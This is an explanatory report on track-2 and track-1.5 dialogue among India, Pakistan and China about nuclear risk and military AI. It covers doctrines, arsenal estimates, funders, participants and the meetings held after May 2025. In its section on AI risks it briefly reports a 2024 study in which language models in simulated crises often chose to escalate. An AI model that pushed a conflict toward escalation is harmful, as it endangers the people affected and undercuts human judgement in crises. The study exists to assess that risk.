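# Unofficial dialogue on nuclear risk and military AI between India, Pakistan and China

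## What track-2 dialogue is, and the nuclear relations it deals with

Track-2 dialogue is unofficial discussion between people from rival states who have no authority to negotiate for their governments. Among India, Pakistan and China, these people are mostly retired diplomats, retired military officers and scholars. Nuclear weapons, which all three countries have, are one of their main subjects. India has fought wars with both of the others, but it holds few official talks on nuclear matters with Pakistan and none with China, which leaves much for unofficial meetings to discuss. More recently, some of these meetings have also discussed military AI, meaning AI that armed forces use for surveillance, decision support, cyber operations, information warfare or weapons.

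### Who talks, and on whose authority

Track 1 is official diplomacy, in which serving representatives meet under instructions and their statements commit their governments. In track 2, participants speak for themselves and cannot commit anyone else. A track 1.5 meeting includes some serving officials, but they attend in a personal capacity, so a ministry can listen, and perhaps try out an idea, without committing to it. A backchannel can look like track 2 because both are private, but it is official. Leaders authorise the envoys, who report back to them, and the two sides can strike bargains. An observer who confuses a backchannel with track 2 may mistake a retired general's personal opinion for an offer from the army.

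Track-2 dialogue is older than its name, which comes from Joseph Montville, an American diplomat. In *Track II Diplomacy*, he recalls a week-long meeting on US-Soviet relations in 1980 at the Esalen Institute, a retreat centre in California. The Soviet Union had just invaded Afghanistan, and the Carter administration had cut off cultural and educational exchanges in protest. When the organisers asked the 40 or so guests why they had come, Montville replied that his job was "track one" diplomacy and that Esalen's citizen exchanges were "track two". The phrase reached print in *Foreign Policy* in 1981–82, which probably explains why Peter Jones's *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice* dates it to 1981 and CIPS's *Track Two Diplomacy at Sixty* to 1980.

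Montville's case for track 2 is that leaders need to look strong and wary in front of an adversary, so they can't easily explore a compromise aloud. Private citizens can, without having to bargain for advantage. Montville insisted that track 2 was "in no way a substitute" for official diplomacy, but some officials still had doubts. George Shultz, the US Secretary of State for most of the 1980s, later admitted that, while in office, he had worried that track 2 would get in the way of official efforts and confuse others about where the United States stood. He came to accept it after leaving government, but Global Brief's *The Future of Track Two Diplomacy* (2015) mentions governments that accuse such dialogues of intruding on policy-making.

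Most track-2 meetings follow the same few rules. Participants attend in a personal capacity, so a retired admiral who suggests a concession does not commit the navy to it. They do not attribute remarks afterwards, usually under the Chatham House Rule, which lets them use what they heard but not reveal who said it. The meeting takes place on neutral ground, typically in a third country, which spares both sides the politics of hosting or visiting the rival and sometimes avoids visa problems. A third party, such as a university or a research institute, convenes it. According to CIPS, the third party acts more as a facilitator than as a mediator, helping participants work out their own proposals instead of offering a solution.

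Because these rules prevent people from saying who proposed what, it is hard to show later that a government took an idea from the meeting. Practitioners call the passage of ideas into government "transfer", and *Incorporating Best Practices into Design and Facilitation of Track Two Initiatives* treats it as the step that should ideally follow the private discussion, though it does not follow automatically. There are therefore two questions to ask about any track-2 meeting: whether the participants discussed a subject that their governments would not, and whether any government changed its position as a result. A meeting on nuclear doctrine, for example, can clearly do the first without leading to the second, or without anyone outside government being able to tell whether it did.

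### Three nuclear relations

China has by far the largest of the three arsenals. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates that China had about 620 warheads in January 2026, India about 190 and Pakistan about 170. Over the previous year, China had added roughly 20 and India a few, while Pakistan's total had not changed. The Federation of American Scientists, a US research group, also estimated India's arsenal at about 190 in September 2026, including 30 warheads for missiles still in production, according to Telangana Today's *India's nuclear arsenal estimated at 190 warheads* (2026). This is weak confirmation of the SIPRI figure, because Kristensen and Korda also lead the Federation's nuclear project.

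All of these are estimates, and Pakistan's is especially uncertain because its government has never disclosed the size of its arsenal. In *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) calculate that the country's weapon-grade uranium and plutonium could in theory supply 308 to 569 warheads. They estimate that it has 170 after allowing for warhead design, the number of launchers and the material that Pakistan probably holds in reserve.

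The danger is most immediate between India and Pakistan. The two neighbours still dispute territory in Kashmir, fought for four days in May 2025, and have only a handful of official nuclear agreements, such as one requiring advance notice of ballistic missile tests. Their nuclear doctrines also conflict.

In January 2003 the Prime Minister's Office (2003) published a summary of India's nuclear doctrine, which includes a no-first-use (NFU) pledge with an exception. India would use nuclear weapons only in retaliation for a nuclear attack on its territory or on its forces anywhere, and that retaliation would be massive. The exception is that India kept the option of responding with nuclear weapons to a major biological or chemical attack.

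People inside and outside India dispute how much the pledge is worth. Two weeks before the government published the doctrine, its National Security Advisory Board suggested in a report that India consider withdrawing the commitment. *India and the Policy of No First Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2018) recounts this episode and similar ones, and concludes that the pledge is not a reliable guide to what Indian leaders would do in a war. Still, India has officially kept the policy for more than two decades.

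Pakistan does not promise to refrain from using nuclear weapons first. Its leaders were long vague about this, but in May 2024 Khalid Kidwai, a retired lieutenant general who advises the body that controls the country's nuclear weapons, told a seminar in Islamabad that "Pakistan does not have a No First Use policy", according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. The country's doctrine, which it calls full spectrum deterrence, relies on nuclear weapons of many ranges and yields, including short-range ones, to deter a conventional invasion as well as a nuclear attack.

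The reason is that India has the stronger army. Pakistani planners believe that India developed a plan, known as Cold Start, to seize some territory within days while stopping short of whatever would provoke a nuclear reply. Pakistan responded with the Nasr, a short-range missile that could carry a low-yield warhead against an advancing force. Kazmi (2026), in *Denying Space for War in South Asia*, defends that logic and maintains that Pakistan never described the Nasr as a tactical nuclear weapon. That claim is hard to reconcile with the record that Kristensen and colleagues assemble. In 2015 Kidwai, explaining why Pakistan built the Nasr, credited "the variety of tactical nuclear weapons" in its inventory with blocking serious Indian operations. Whatever the Nasr is called, an Indian participant in a dialogue who proposes a mutual NFU pledge is asking Pakistan to give up the threat it uses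 to offset India's larger army.

China and India, by contrast, both declare NFU. China's version has no exception for chemical or biological attack. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, notes that Beijing repeated the pledge in white papers of May and November 2025, along with a commitment to keep its forces at the minimum that national security requires. (The minimum has been rising.)

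The nuclear relation between India and China is distinctive because India pays far more attention to China than China pays to India. The Carnegie Endowment's *At a Crossroads?* (2020) draws on interviews with a dozen Chinese academics, analysts and military officers, hardly any of whom thought of India as a nuclear problem. They saw Indian technology as at least a decade behind and Indian nuclear weapons as a bid for prestige. The paper calls this "decoupled deterrence": India reacts to what China builds, while China builds with the United States in mind and doesn't react to India. The interviews took place in late 2019, before the deadly border clash in the Galwan Valley in June 2020. According to the paper, the clash would probably not have changed the answers much, but that assessment came within weeks of it. China also declines to treat India as a nuclear-weapon state, which makes official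 talks between them even harder.

China and Pakistan are partners, so they have no nuclear rivalry to manage, but their partnership matters because India has to plan against both. South Asian Voices (2026), an online journal on the region's security, describes a chain in which India strengthens its forces with China in mind, and those forces alarm Pakistan. A dialogue between only Indians and Pakistanis therefore leaves out China, which drives part of their dispute.

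China and India have each traditionally kept most or all of their warheads apart from their missiles in peacetime, so a launch takes preparation, giving leaders time to reconsider. Kristensen and Korda think this may be changing. They estimate that China may have deployed up to 34 warheads with operational forces by January 2026, and that India may have begun to put a few on a single submarine for occasional patrols. The numbers are small, and the evidence is partly inference.

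### Where AI can raise nuclear risk

Perry World House (2026), a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, observes that governments find it relatively easy to disavow the commonly feared scenario of a machine that launches missiles by itself. It argues that AI's military effects depend more on how armed forces absorb it than on what any one model can do. As far as outsiders can tell, AI has only a modest place in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, procedures and systems through which a state warns, orders and restrains its nuclear forces. Kristensen and Korda assume that it is used there mainly for support work, such as predicting when equipment needs maintenance or running training simulators.

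*Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer, SIPRI, 2025) points out that conventional and nuclear forces often share missiles, satellites and command systems. AI that an army buys for conventional war can therefore affect nuclear decisions. India, Pakistan and China all field missiles that can carry conventional or nuclear warheads.

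Of the ways AI could raise nuclear risk, surveillance is probably the one that strategists in the region discuss most readily. Nuclear forces survive a first strike largely by hiding, with launchers moving around and submarines staying under water. AI can search satellite images and other sensor data much faster than human analysts, and may find forces that used to stay hidden. In a crisis, a government that believes its launchers can now be found has a reason to disperse them, mate warheads with missiles or, at the extreme, fire before it loses them, even if that belief is wrong. Destroying hardened and scattered targets takes a great deal of firepower even when their location is known, and the SIPRI paper says large, varied arsenals should remain secure for now. It says this is less certain for small arsenals, including India's and Pakistan's. The side doing the tracking could also trust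 its data too much and attack in the mistaken belief that it will destroy every weapon.

Early-warning operators have to judge whether a pattern on radar or satellite sensors is an incoming attack, and AI can help them classify it sooner. But there are no real nuclear attacks to train such a system on, so an unusual, harmless event may be labelled as a launch. If the operator passes the alert up, leaders may retaliate against an attack that never happened. The standard example of a person stopping a false alarm from going further is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 judged an alert to be false and chose not to report it. Operators in South Asia would have less time to decide, because missiles between neighbours arrive sooner. Even if they correctly detect a dual-capable missile, they would have to guess whether it carries a nuclear warhead. Storing warheads separately from missiles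 helps, because a state that needs hours to prepare a launch can't retaliate within minutes of a false alarm. Each warhead that China or India keeps ready to fire removes some of this protection.

Decision-support systems worry some analysts more because they work further from the launch order. They gather intelligence, predict what the adversary will do and may recommend a response. According to the SIPRI paper, AI is good at predictions based on physics, such as where a missile will land, but much worse at inferring intentions. If a system mistakes a defensive troop movement for preparation for an offensive, the commander has little time and cannot see how it reached that conclusion. Commanders are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. The commander might therefore strike first, and the other side would respond to a real attack. The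 Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) adds that a machine-generated list of options may leave out the creative, less violent ones.

In a 2024 study cited by the SIPRI paper, Rivera and colleagues ran language models through fictional crises and found that the models often chose to escalate. Those models are several generations old, so the finding is weak evidence about current systems. But however current systems behave, a rule that a human must decide offers limited protection if everything that person knows about the situation comes from a machine. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* also finds that states broadly agree on human control over nuclear decisions but have no common definition of it.

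A cyber operation can escalate a crisis if the victim misreads its motive. One side might use AI to find and exploit a weakness in a military satellite network, hoping to blind the other's conventional forces. If the same network carries nuclear warnings or orders, the victim sees its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) failing during a crisis and cannot tell what the intruder wanted. The cautious assumption is that a disarming strike is coming, and acting on it means preparing to launch, or launching. An intruder could also tamper with the defenders' AI, so that a system they trust misjudges threats without visibly failing.

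The literature on false information in a crisis is thinner, but Pakistani analysts are clearly aware of the problem. *Stability under Pressure* (Akhtar, 2026) lists information manipulation alongside drones, missile defence and AI-enabled surveillance among the pressures on Pakistan's forces. Someone could release a convincing fake video of a strike on a nuclear site, or of a leader announcing an attack. It could spread within minutes and lead the public to demand a response, and leaders might believe it or feel unable to wait for their own people to check it. Decision-support systems that draw on open sources may also process the clip and present it as intelligence, so that one forgery looks like two separate reports. Even genuine footage can be hard to interpret. In May 2025 local videos appeared to show an explosion at Pakistan's Kirana Hills, a site with historical links to the nuclear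 programme, and India's air force denied targeting it.

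## Who organises the dialogues and who pays for them

Meetings between retired generals and diplomats from India and Pakistan need a host both sides accept and someone to pay for flights and a hotel. Foreign governments and foundations have paid most of these costs since the first regular series began in 1991. The UK publishes how much it gives each organiser, but most other funders publish little, so only part of the funding is publicly known.

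### The main India-Pakistan series

The Neemrana Dialogue, named after a fort in Rajasthan, grew out of a crisis in spring 1990, when tension between India and Pakistan over an insurgency in Kashmir alarmed the US government, which sent Robert Gates, then deputy national security adviser, to both capitals. Shah (1997) recounts in *Non-Official Dialogue between India and Pakistan* that Gates proposed an unofficial dialogue that could continue if official contact broke down. The United States Information Service (USIS), which handled American public diplomacy abroad, organised the first discussions among Indian and Pakistani experts that year.

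The 1990 talks probably explain why sources disagree about when Neemrana began. Akhter's *Prospects of Multi-Track Diplomacy in India-Pakistan Relations* dates it to 1990, but Shah puts its first meeting in 1991, and Dawn reports that the meeting took place in October 1991 and that USIS sponsored it. Neemrana therefore began in 1991, and the 1990 talks were a forerunner.

Neemrana has never met on a regular schedule. Political tension delayed several meetings in the 1990s, and the series later lapsed for some years, until an Indian delegation went to Islamabad to revive it in April 2018. Its early subjects included Kashmir and trade. The Ford Foundation paid for the first years, according to The News' *Pakistan, India revive Track-II diplomacy*, though the amounts are not public. Firstpost's *Neemrana Dialogue* quotes TCA Raghavan, a former Indian high commissioner to Pakistan, as saying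 that Neemrana "had more India-Pakistan character" than other initiatives, which third parties mostly funded. That is hard to reconcile with its American origins. He may have meant that both countries' foreign ministries have associated themselves with it.

The Pugwash Conferences, an international network of scientists dating from 1957, have no standing India-Pakistan group and call meetings as the need arises. In December 2004, for example, Pugwash brought Indians and Pakistanis to Kathmandu together with people from both sides of divided Kashmir, and it held another meeting in Islamabad in March 2006. The funding for its South Asian meetings is hard to trace.

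The Chaophraya Dialogue is named after the river that runs through Bangkok, where it usually meets. Panda's *The India-Pakistan Chaophraya Dialogue* says it began just after the Mumbai attack of November 2008, when India and Pakistan had suspended official talks. The Jinnah Institute's *Chaophraya Dialogue 14* (2014) places the June 2014 meeting in the dialogue's sixth year, which fits a start between December 2008 and mid-2009.

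The Jinnah Institute, a Pakistani think tank, has hosted the series since at least January 2011. Its president at the time, Sherry Rehman, was also a member of parliament for the governing party. The institute's partner has changed more than once. It was the Australia India Institute by 2012 and is now the Council for Strategic and Defense Research (CSDR) in New Delhi, which runs the dialogue with the Jinnah Institute under the name Chao Track. The series went from its sixth round in January 2011 to its fourteenth in June 2014, a little over two rounds a year, and there were three meetings in 2024.

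Peter Jones, a professor at the University of Ottawa and a specialist in track 2, leads the Ottawa Dialogue, which began in 2009. The first three rounds were held in Ottawa, Bangkok and Copenhagen, according to Rediff's *India, Pak must restrict nuclear arms race*. In July 2011 the group met at Stanford University's Hoover Institution in California, as the United States Institute of Peace (USIP, 2011) announced. USIP, which Congress created and funds, was a partner in the dialogue and also supported it.

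The Ottawa Dialogue soon divided into strands. CIPS's *Afghan President Hamid Karzai Endorses Ottawa Dialogue* (2012) lists four, including one on nuclear stability and another on conventional military confidence-building measures (CBMs). A later strand brought together retired intelligence officials. According to the University of Ottawa, about 70 people took part in all.

| Series | Began | Organisers | Venues and frequency | Main subjects | Known funders |
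|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neemrana | 1991 | USIS at first, then Indian and Pakistani groups | Neemrana, Islamabad; irregular | Kashmir, trade | USIS, Ford Foundation |
| Pugwash | 1957 (worldwide) | Pugwash Conferences | Kathmandu, Islamabad; occasional | Kashmir, nuclear weapons | Not established |
| Chaophraya, now Chao Track | 2008–09 | Jinnah Institute; now with CSDR | Mostly Bangkok; often two or three a year | Crisis management, Kashmir, nuclear risk | UK government |
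| Ottawa Dialogue | 2009 | University of Ottawa with partners | Several countries; at least yearly in 2011–12 | Nuclear stability, military CBMs, intelligence | US government bodies, Hewlett Foundation, Carnegie Corporation |

Two British groups are also important organisers of nuclear dialogues. The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) runs track 1.5 conferences on South Asian security, along with workshops on crisis management and nuclear issues. The British American Security Information Council (BASIC), a small think tank, brought Indians and Pakistanis to Manama in November 2024 and Istanbul in February 2025 to discuss new military technologies, including AI.

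### Where the money comes from

The UK's funding is the most clearly documented. Its Pakistan Regional Stability Programme funded the IISS meetings and both hosts of the Chao Track. The UK government published the sums in its *Annual Review/Programme Completion Review (21/22)*, *Annual Review (2022/2023)* and *CSSF Programme Summary 2023-24*.

| Organiser | Spent, 2021–22 | Spent, 2022–23 | Budget, 2023–24 |
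|---|---|---|---|
| IISS | £475,903 | £708,153 | £725,000 |
| Jinnah Institute | £146,015 | £241,914 | None listed |
| CSDR | £135,798 | £236,422 | £71,000 |

In the first of those years, the money paid for two regional security dialogues, one Chao Track meeting, a crisis management workshop and four roundtables. Covid restrictions had limited travel, which may explain some of the increase the following year. The IISS, a British institute whose meetings include serving officials, received more than the other two combined.

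The Counter Proliferation and Arms Control Centre, a separate part of the British government, funded the BASIC talks. *Emerging and Disruptive Technologies in South Asia* (Repussard, Wheeler and Cervasio, 2025) acknowledges the grant but doesn't give its size.

American government money is harder to add up. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, co-organised the Ottawa Dialogue's talks on conventional forces. It listed the supporters as USIP, Stanford University and the Near East South Asia Center, part of the US Defense Department's National Defense University, but gave no sums (Atlantic Council 2012). USIP's Pakistan program also supported a separate track-2 series on normalising relations, according to USIP's *The Quest for India-Pakistan Normalization*.

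Foundations have often paid for individual projects or strands. The Hewlett Foundation's *University of Ottawa* (2009) records a grant of $30,000 for a year of nuclear dialogue, which is small compared with the British contracts. The Carnegie Corporation's *University of Ottawa* lists grants in 2013 and 2016 for the intelligence strand, without amounts. (The Carnegie Corporation is a grant-making foundation, separate from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank.) The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, supported talks among India, Pakistan and China that the Institute of Peace and Conflict Studies in New Delhi organised. Sarin's *Debriefing the India-China-Pakistan Strategic Dialogue* (2009) records two rounds, in Colombo in December 2008 and Shanghai in August 2009. German political foundations have also sponsored meetings.

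Universities usually supply staff, rooms and credibility. Kanwal, in *India-Pakistan Track II Peace Making Efforts*, notes that several foreign universities raise the funds from their own governments, so a government may be funding a dialogue even when the invitation names only a university.

Local money is scarce, with exceptions such as a dialogue that the Rajiv Gandhi Foundation hosted in Delhi in 1996. Shah argues that local donors are discouraged because both governments regard security as their own business, and that Pakistan's smaller private sector leaves Pakistanis even more dependent on foreigners. He concludes that unofficial dialogue would not have happened without foreign initiative and funding. The Ford Foundation partly funded his paper, but the early history of Neemrana is consistent with his conclusion.

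### How the funding has shrunk

The MacArthur Foundation, long one of the largest private funders of nuclear policy work, announced in 2021 that it would leave the field. Its exit reduced the money available to the think tanks and universities that might convene such meetings. It is unclear how much of the foundation's money had been reaching India-Pakistan dialogues, so there is little basis for blaming its exit for the decline of any one series.

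In the middle of 2022–23, the UK cut the aid portion of its regional programme from £5.61 million to £3.5 million. Much of the cut came from work on wider regional connections, while spending on the three dialogue organisers rose from about £760,000 to £1.19 million.

Funding for the Chao Track looks much worse the next year, with no entry for the Jinnah Institute and only a three-month CSDR contract for a working group on strategic stability. These figures may not be reliable, because several of the other budget lines match the previous year's contract values to the nearest thousand pounds, and officials may have carried them over. The listed projects also account for only £2.66 million of the £3.73 million in aid allocated, so the summary may omit some spending.

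The Chao Track continued in 2024, meeting in January, while the CSDR contract was running, and again in June and October. The Jinnah Institute's notice of the October meeting, *The Chao Track* (2024), names the two hosts but no funder. The British programme was due to end in March 2025, a few weeks before India and Pakistan fought.

In March 2025 the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency abruptly dismissed between 200 and 300 people at the headquarters of the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), according to staff members cited in the Kyiv Independent's *Trump fires nearly all staff at US peace institute, WP reports*. USIP won a court ruling on 19 May and had reopened by June, according to its *Operating Status of the United States Institute of Peace* (2025), but an appeals court suspended the ruling later that month. In its plan for the 2026 financial year, USIP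 still promised to draw on its "deep regional expertise and relationships in India and Pakistan", much of which the dismissals had put at risk.

In *USIP, the Wilson Center, and the Politics of Wrecking*, Staniland (2025) believed that USIP had held the densest concentration of full-time South Asia specialists in Washington outside the government. He also pointed to losses at the Wilson Center, another Washington research institute, and to the loss of junior posts where people had learned the subject. Replacing a dialogue's sponsor is easier than replacing an organiser whom both sides have known for ten years.

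The Ottawa Dialogue and the normalisation talks have the clearest links to USIP. The documented support for Ottawa dates from 2011 and 2012, and it isn't clear that either series still depended on USIP when the cuts came. Salar's *India-Pak crisis intensifies as Track II diplomacy fades* (2025) blames funding problems for weakening India-Pakistan networks in general, but names no series that closed. It also blames the two governments' reluctance to talk, which more money would not fix.

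### Whether funders set the agenda

Foreign funding has drawn suspicion since the dialogues began. In the 1990s many South Asians saw American funding as an attempt to impose American nonproliferation terms on the region. Shah reports that American funders attributed this suspicion to a colonial mindset, an explanation that did little to address the concern.

In 1992, George Perkovich of the W. Alton Jones Foundation, one of the American funders of such work, and a British academic began planning a summer school for young scholars, scientists and journalists from the region. Critics complained that its mostly American teachers were biased against nuclear weapons. Shah found the complaint "somewhat valid", and the organisers replaced nuclear arms control with broader topics such as cooperative security. Even while the Americans controlled the syllabus, the school did not produce the opinions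 they may have hoped for. One foundation officer complained that no former student had spoken against the prevailing view when India debated the treaty banning nuclear tests.

A fiercer row followed in 2012, after the Ottawa Dialogue's group on conventional forces backed a plan to demilitarise the Siachen Glacier, where Indian and Pakistani troops face each other. In Indian Defence Review's *Discussion on Siachen De-militarization with Air Chief Marshal Tyagi, Co-chair Track-II* (2012), a critic alleged, without offering evidence, that Pakistan's military was behind the funding. He attributed the talks to an "Atlantic Council of Ottawa", apparently merging the two organisers into one. The supporters the Atlantic Council had named a month earlier were all American. The critic reported that Shashi Tyagi, the retired Indian air chief who co-chaired the group, replied that the organisers had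 chosen the members and covered the costs, but that the views were the participants' own.

*Siachen*, from the Indian defence think tank IDSA, made a more careful objection, complaining that institutes with links to the United States and NATO seemed to be promoting a withdrawal without settling who owned the territory. The American support is documented, but neither critic shows that the Americans wanted this particular plan. In K4DM's *University of Ottawa Ottawa Dialogue* (2021), the Ottawa Dialogue describes itself as "guided by the needs of the parties in conflict", a statement of principle that any organiser would make.

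Comparing subjects across funders is a better test, though a rough one. Hewlett's 2009 grant was for work on how India and Pakistan would respond if President Obama succeeded with the disarmament agenda he had set out in Prague that April. The description of Carnegie's 2016 grant to the same university emphasised terrorism and Kashmir as the two countries' own central issues. The subjects differed, but applicants describe projects to suit the funder, so the grant descriptions can't show who chose the subjects. The topics at the nuclear group's July 2011 meeting included escalation control, deterrence and civilian nuclear cooperation, which concern the region at least as much as the United States.

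The Chao Track's agenda has mostly followed events. In January 2011, Dawn reported that the main focus would be nuclear safety and security, alongside the resumption of official talks. The June 2014 round covered the new government in New Delhi, and the January 2024 meeting covered the elections due in both countries. Restarting official or backchannel talks was on the agenda in both 2011 and 2024, although the Indian partners had changed and the funding arrangements probably had too. This suggests that the participants bring their own priorities regardless of who funds the meetings.

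British officials wanted more influence. The reviewers of the 2021–22 programme found that organisers sometimes consulted the Foreign Office about relevance and invitations, but not consistently, and recommended that its staff regularly help write agendas and nominate participants. This advice suggests that the Foreign Office did not already control the meetings. A year later, reviewers found that attempts to broaden the Chao Track's topics had produced parallel events with separate participants, which did not connect with the main security discussions. They also doubted that purely local organisers could escape pressure from their own governments, so replacing foreign money with local money might only change where the pressure comes from.

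The Pakistan-India People's Forum for Peace and Democracy, a citizens' movement of the 1990s, took no foreign or government money. Its aims still included regional disarmament and a ban on producing material for nuclear weapons, so Western funders can't be the only reason these subjects come up. This independence didn't protect it from accusations of disloyalty. After its Islamabad chapter held a seminar on an Indian missile in 1996, Urdu newspapers demanded treason proceedings against the speakers.

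Funders have the most influence when they decide which meetings to pay for. The BASIC talks are the clearest example. The British grant was for a project on "emerging nuclear risks", and BASIC surveyed experts about specific technologies before it held the two meetings, so AI was on the agenda from the start. Without the grant, these discussions would probably not have taken place. Participants still influenced the results, since two Indians and two Pakistanis wrote the chapter of proposals that followed the Istanbul meeting.

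## Who takes part and how far governments control them

Funders decide which meetings happen, but a meeting's usefulness to either government depends mostly on who attends. Guest lists are rarely public, but *'Ottawa Dialogue'* (Jacob, 2010) names everyone at the Ottawa Dialogue's third round, a meeting on nuclear issues that Jacob attended in Copenhagen in June 2010.

### The typical participant

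The 16 people in Copenhagen were four former diplomats, four retired military officers and eight scholars or think-tank staff. None held a government post. Three of the diplomats had served as foreign secretary (the top civil servant in the foreign ministry). Vice Admiral Vijay Shankar had led the command that runs India's nuclear forces. The scholars included Ramamurti Rajaraman, an emeritus professor of theoretical physics.

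The group was unbalanced, with nine Indians, six Pakistanis and Shuja Nawaz of the Atlantic Council. Three of the four retired officers were Indian admirals, and the fourth came from Pakistan's air force. No retired army officer from either country attended, although the army dominates nuclear policy in Pakistan. Talat Masood, a retired Pakistani lieutenant general, belonged to the group but could not attend.

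Organisers choosing participants face a trade-off between access and independence. A former foreign secretary can call a successor and pass on what the other side said, but people that close to government tend to share its assumptions and risk losing their access if they stray far from its positions. A university physicist can propose a cap on warheads without risking much, but probably nobody in the ministry will hear about it. Nuclear doctrine is especially hard to discuss because retired commanders can't reveal how the forces really operate, which leaves scholars to speak freely from public information alone. Inviting both groups, as Ottawa did, helps if the former officials pass the scholars' ideas on to their governments.

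### The meetings since May 2025

Unofficial meetings between Indians and Pakistanis resumed about two months after the conflict of May 2025, while the two governments had almost no formal contact. Most of what outsiders know about these meetings comes from an April 2026 Hindustan Times report, summarised in The Financial Express' *India, Pakistan 'held backchannel talks' after Op Sindoor* (2026), and from ThePrint's *India-Pakistan held 3 rounds of Track II talks after Op Sindoor* (2026).

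| Date | Place | Organiser | Reported participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | London | IISS | Serving Pakistani officers; no serving Indians |
| October 2025 | Muscat | IISS | Some serving officials, nationality not reported |
| 2025, month unknown | Unknown | An Ottawa-based group | Not reported |
| December 2025 | Thailand | Chao Track | Experts, former officials, politicians |
| February 2026 | Doha | A UK-based think tank | Some military presence on both sides, more diplomats |
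| June 2026 | Colombo | IISS | One serving Pakistani official; reports conflict on India |

Some newspapers called these backchannel talks, but none reported that either country's leaders had authorised envoys, so they were track 2 or track 1.5.

ThePrint reports at least three rounds and the Hindustan Times at least four. In Al Jazeera's *Are India and Pakistan quietly preparing to restart dialogue?*, Jauhar Saleem, a former Pakistani diplomat, also gives roughly four, in the same places as the Hindustan Times. The Ottawa-led round brings the total to five before Colombo, not counting the crisis simulations in Bahrain in February 2026. ThePrint also describes a December round on military-to-military relations in an unnamed capital east of India. This was probably the Chao Track meeting, because ThePrint says one of the rounds used an older format in such a capital, and the Chao Track usually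 meets in Bangkok. The match is imperfect because ThePrint mentions only former officers at the December round.

According to The Week's *India Pakistan backchannel talks on despite freeze since Operation Sindoor* (2026), the London meeting was "intense" and the later ones calmer. The agenda has also narrowed. According to the Jinnah Institute's *Track-II Dialogues* (2024), the Chao Track was still discussing confidence-building measures that might lead back to full diplomatic relations in June 2024. ThePrint's sources say that discussions since the conflict have concentrated on preventing escalation, while Kashmir and the Indus Waters Treaty, a river-sharing agreement that India has suspended, have become lower priorities. In one recent round the treaty got minimal attention, even though the governments were arguing about it in public. None of these press accounts mentions nuclear doctrine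 or military AI as a subject, although a focus on escalation ought to leave room for nuclear risk.

A person involved in one of the dialogues told ThePrint that the Pakistan Army had taken more formal control of the process, including who attends for Pakistan and what messages they bring. ThePrint doesn't give the person's name or nationality. Pakistan's decision to send serving officers to London is consistent with this account, but the anonymous source is the only evidence that the army vets the retired people who attend alongside them.

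If the claim is right, Pakistani delegates are now less likely to propose their own ideas about subjects such as short-range nuclear missiles, but what they say is a better guide to the army's thinking. That is useful to India because the army has the decisive voice on such questions. A second participant told ThePrint that New Delhi benefits from the meetings for this reason, describing them as a "sounding board" and a "courier". Tighter control may therefore make track 2 more useful for carrying messages, even if it produces fewer new proposals.

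In early June 2026 ThePrint expected at least two more rounds that year, and Colombo may have been one of them. No later round was publicly known by the end of November, when The Friday Times' *Reviving The Indo-Pakistan Peace Process* (2026) called for track-2 diplomacy to resume. This is only weak evidence that the meetings have stopped, because the organisers kept the earlier ones strictly confidential and the London meeting seems to have gone unreported for nine months.

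### What happened in Colombo

The Colombo meeting took place in the week of 22 June 2026, alongside a regional security conference run by the IISS. NDTV named three participants from each side. The Indians were General M. M. Naravane, a former army chief; Ram Madhav, a former national general secretary of the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP); and Ruchi Ghanashyam, a former diplomat. The Pakistanis were Sherry Rehman, the senator and former ambassador who had led the Jinnah Institute; Isfandiyar Ali Khan Pataudi, a retired major general; and Sajjad Haider Khan, the serving foreign ministry official responsible for South Asia. Singh (2026) reports in *All Channels to Pak are Currently Closed, No Updates Expected* that Pataudi once served in Inter-Services Intelligence, Pakistan's main spy agency.

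NDTV's sources said that the two groups talked for nearly two days, in sessions separate from the conference. They discussed cross-border terrorism, water-sharing, communication during crises and ways to reduce the risk of escalation, but made no substantive breakthrough. Terrorism and water are political disputes of the kind ThePrint had described as receding, so the agenda may depend heavily on who takes part. *Pakistan, India hold Colombo dialogue* (Yousaf, 2026) cites Sri Lankan media reports that the participants also looked for ways to feed their discussions into official channels.

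Reports conflict on whether serving Indian officials took part. Yousaf's sources said foreign ministry officials from both countries attended, which would make the meeting track 1.5. Indian government sources told NDTV that nobody serving in their government was there, and that the meeting therefore wasn't track 1.5. Each account suits the government of the country where it appeared, since Pakistan wants formal engagement, which India says it refuses. NDTV's account is better supported because it names participants, while Yousaf withheld all names and nobody has publicly identified a serving Indian official who attended. Even if no serving Indian officials attended, Khan's presence arguably made the meeting track 1.5, since the Hindustan Times used that label for the London meeting, where only Pakistan had sent serving personnel.

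On 29 June Vikram Misri, India's foreign secretary, told reporters that these were private events organised by private parties, with "no official participation, no official support or involvement" from India. He said the Indians who attended were distinguished people but spoke for themselves, and added, "We really take no cognisance of these events." Misri did not deny that Indians and Pakistanis had met. His account of private individuals giving their own views is close to the standard definition of track 2.

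Madhav (2026) went further in *Why there is no Track 2 diplomacy with Pakistan*, calling the reported dialogue "fictitious" and comparing the coverage to a psychological operation. He says he attended an annual think-tank conference with participants from half a dozen countries, spoke in one session and left. This doesn't rule out separate India-Pakistan sessions after he had gone. He also defines track 2 more narrowly than most practitioners do, as dialogue with the tacit approval of governments, so part of his denial is about what counts as track 2.

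A. S. Dulat, a former head of India's foreign intelligence service who attended track-2 dialogues for nearly 15 years, believes the meeting did take place. In The Wire's *Track II diplomacy rumours fade but Kashmir's call for India-Pakistan dialogue returns*, he says he can't tell who was there, and governments can always deny such meetings because they are unofficial.

### Why a government would deny a meeting it hears about

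Three weeks before Misri spoke, ThePrint had reported that delegations brief senior Indian officials after some of the dialogues, and that the findings reach India's national security officials. This doesn't directly contradict his statement, since Misri is a foreign ministry official and a briefing afterwards doesn't make a private meeting official. But "no cognisance" is hard to take literally if officials elsewhere in the government receive the findings.

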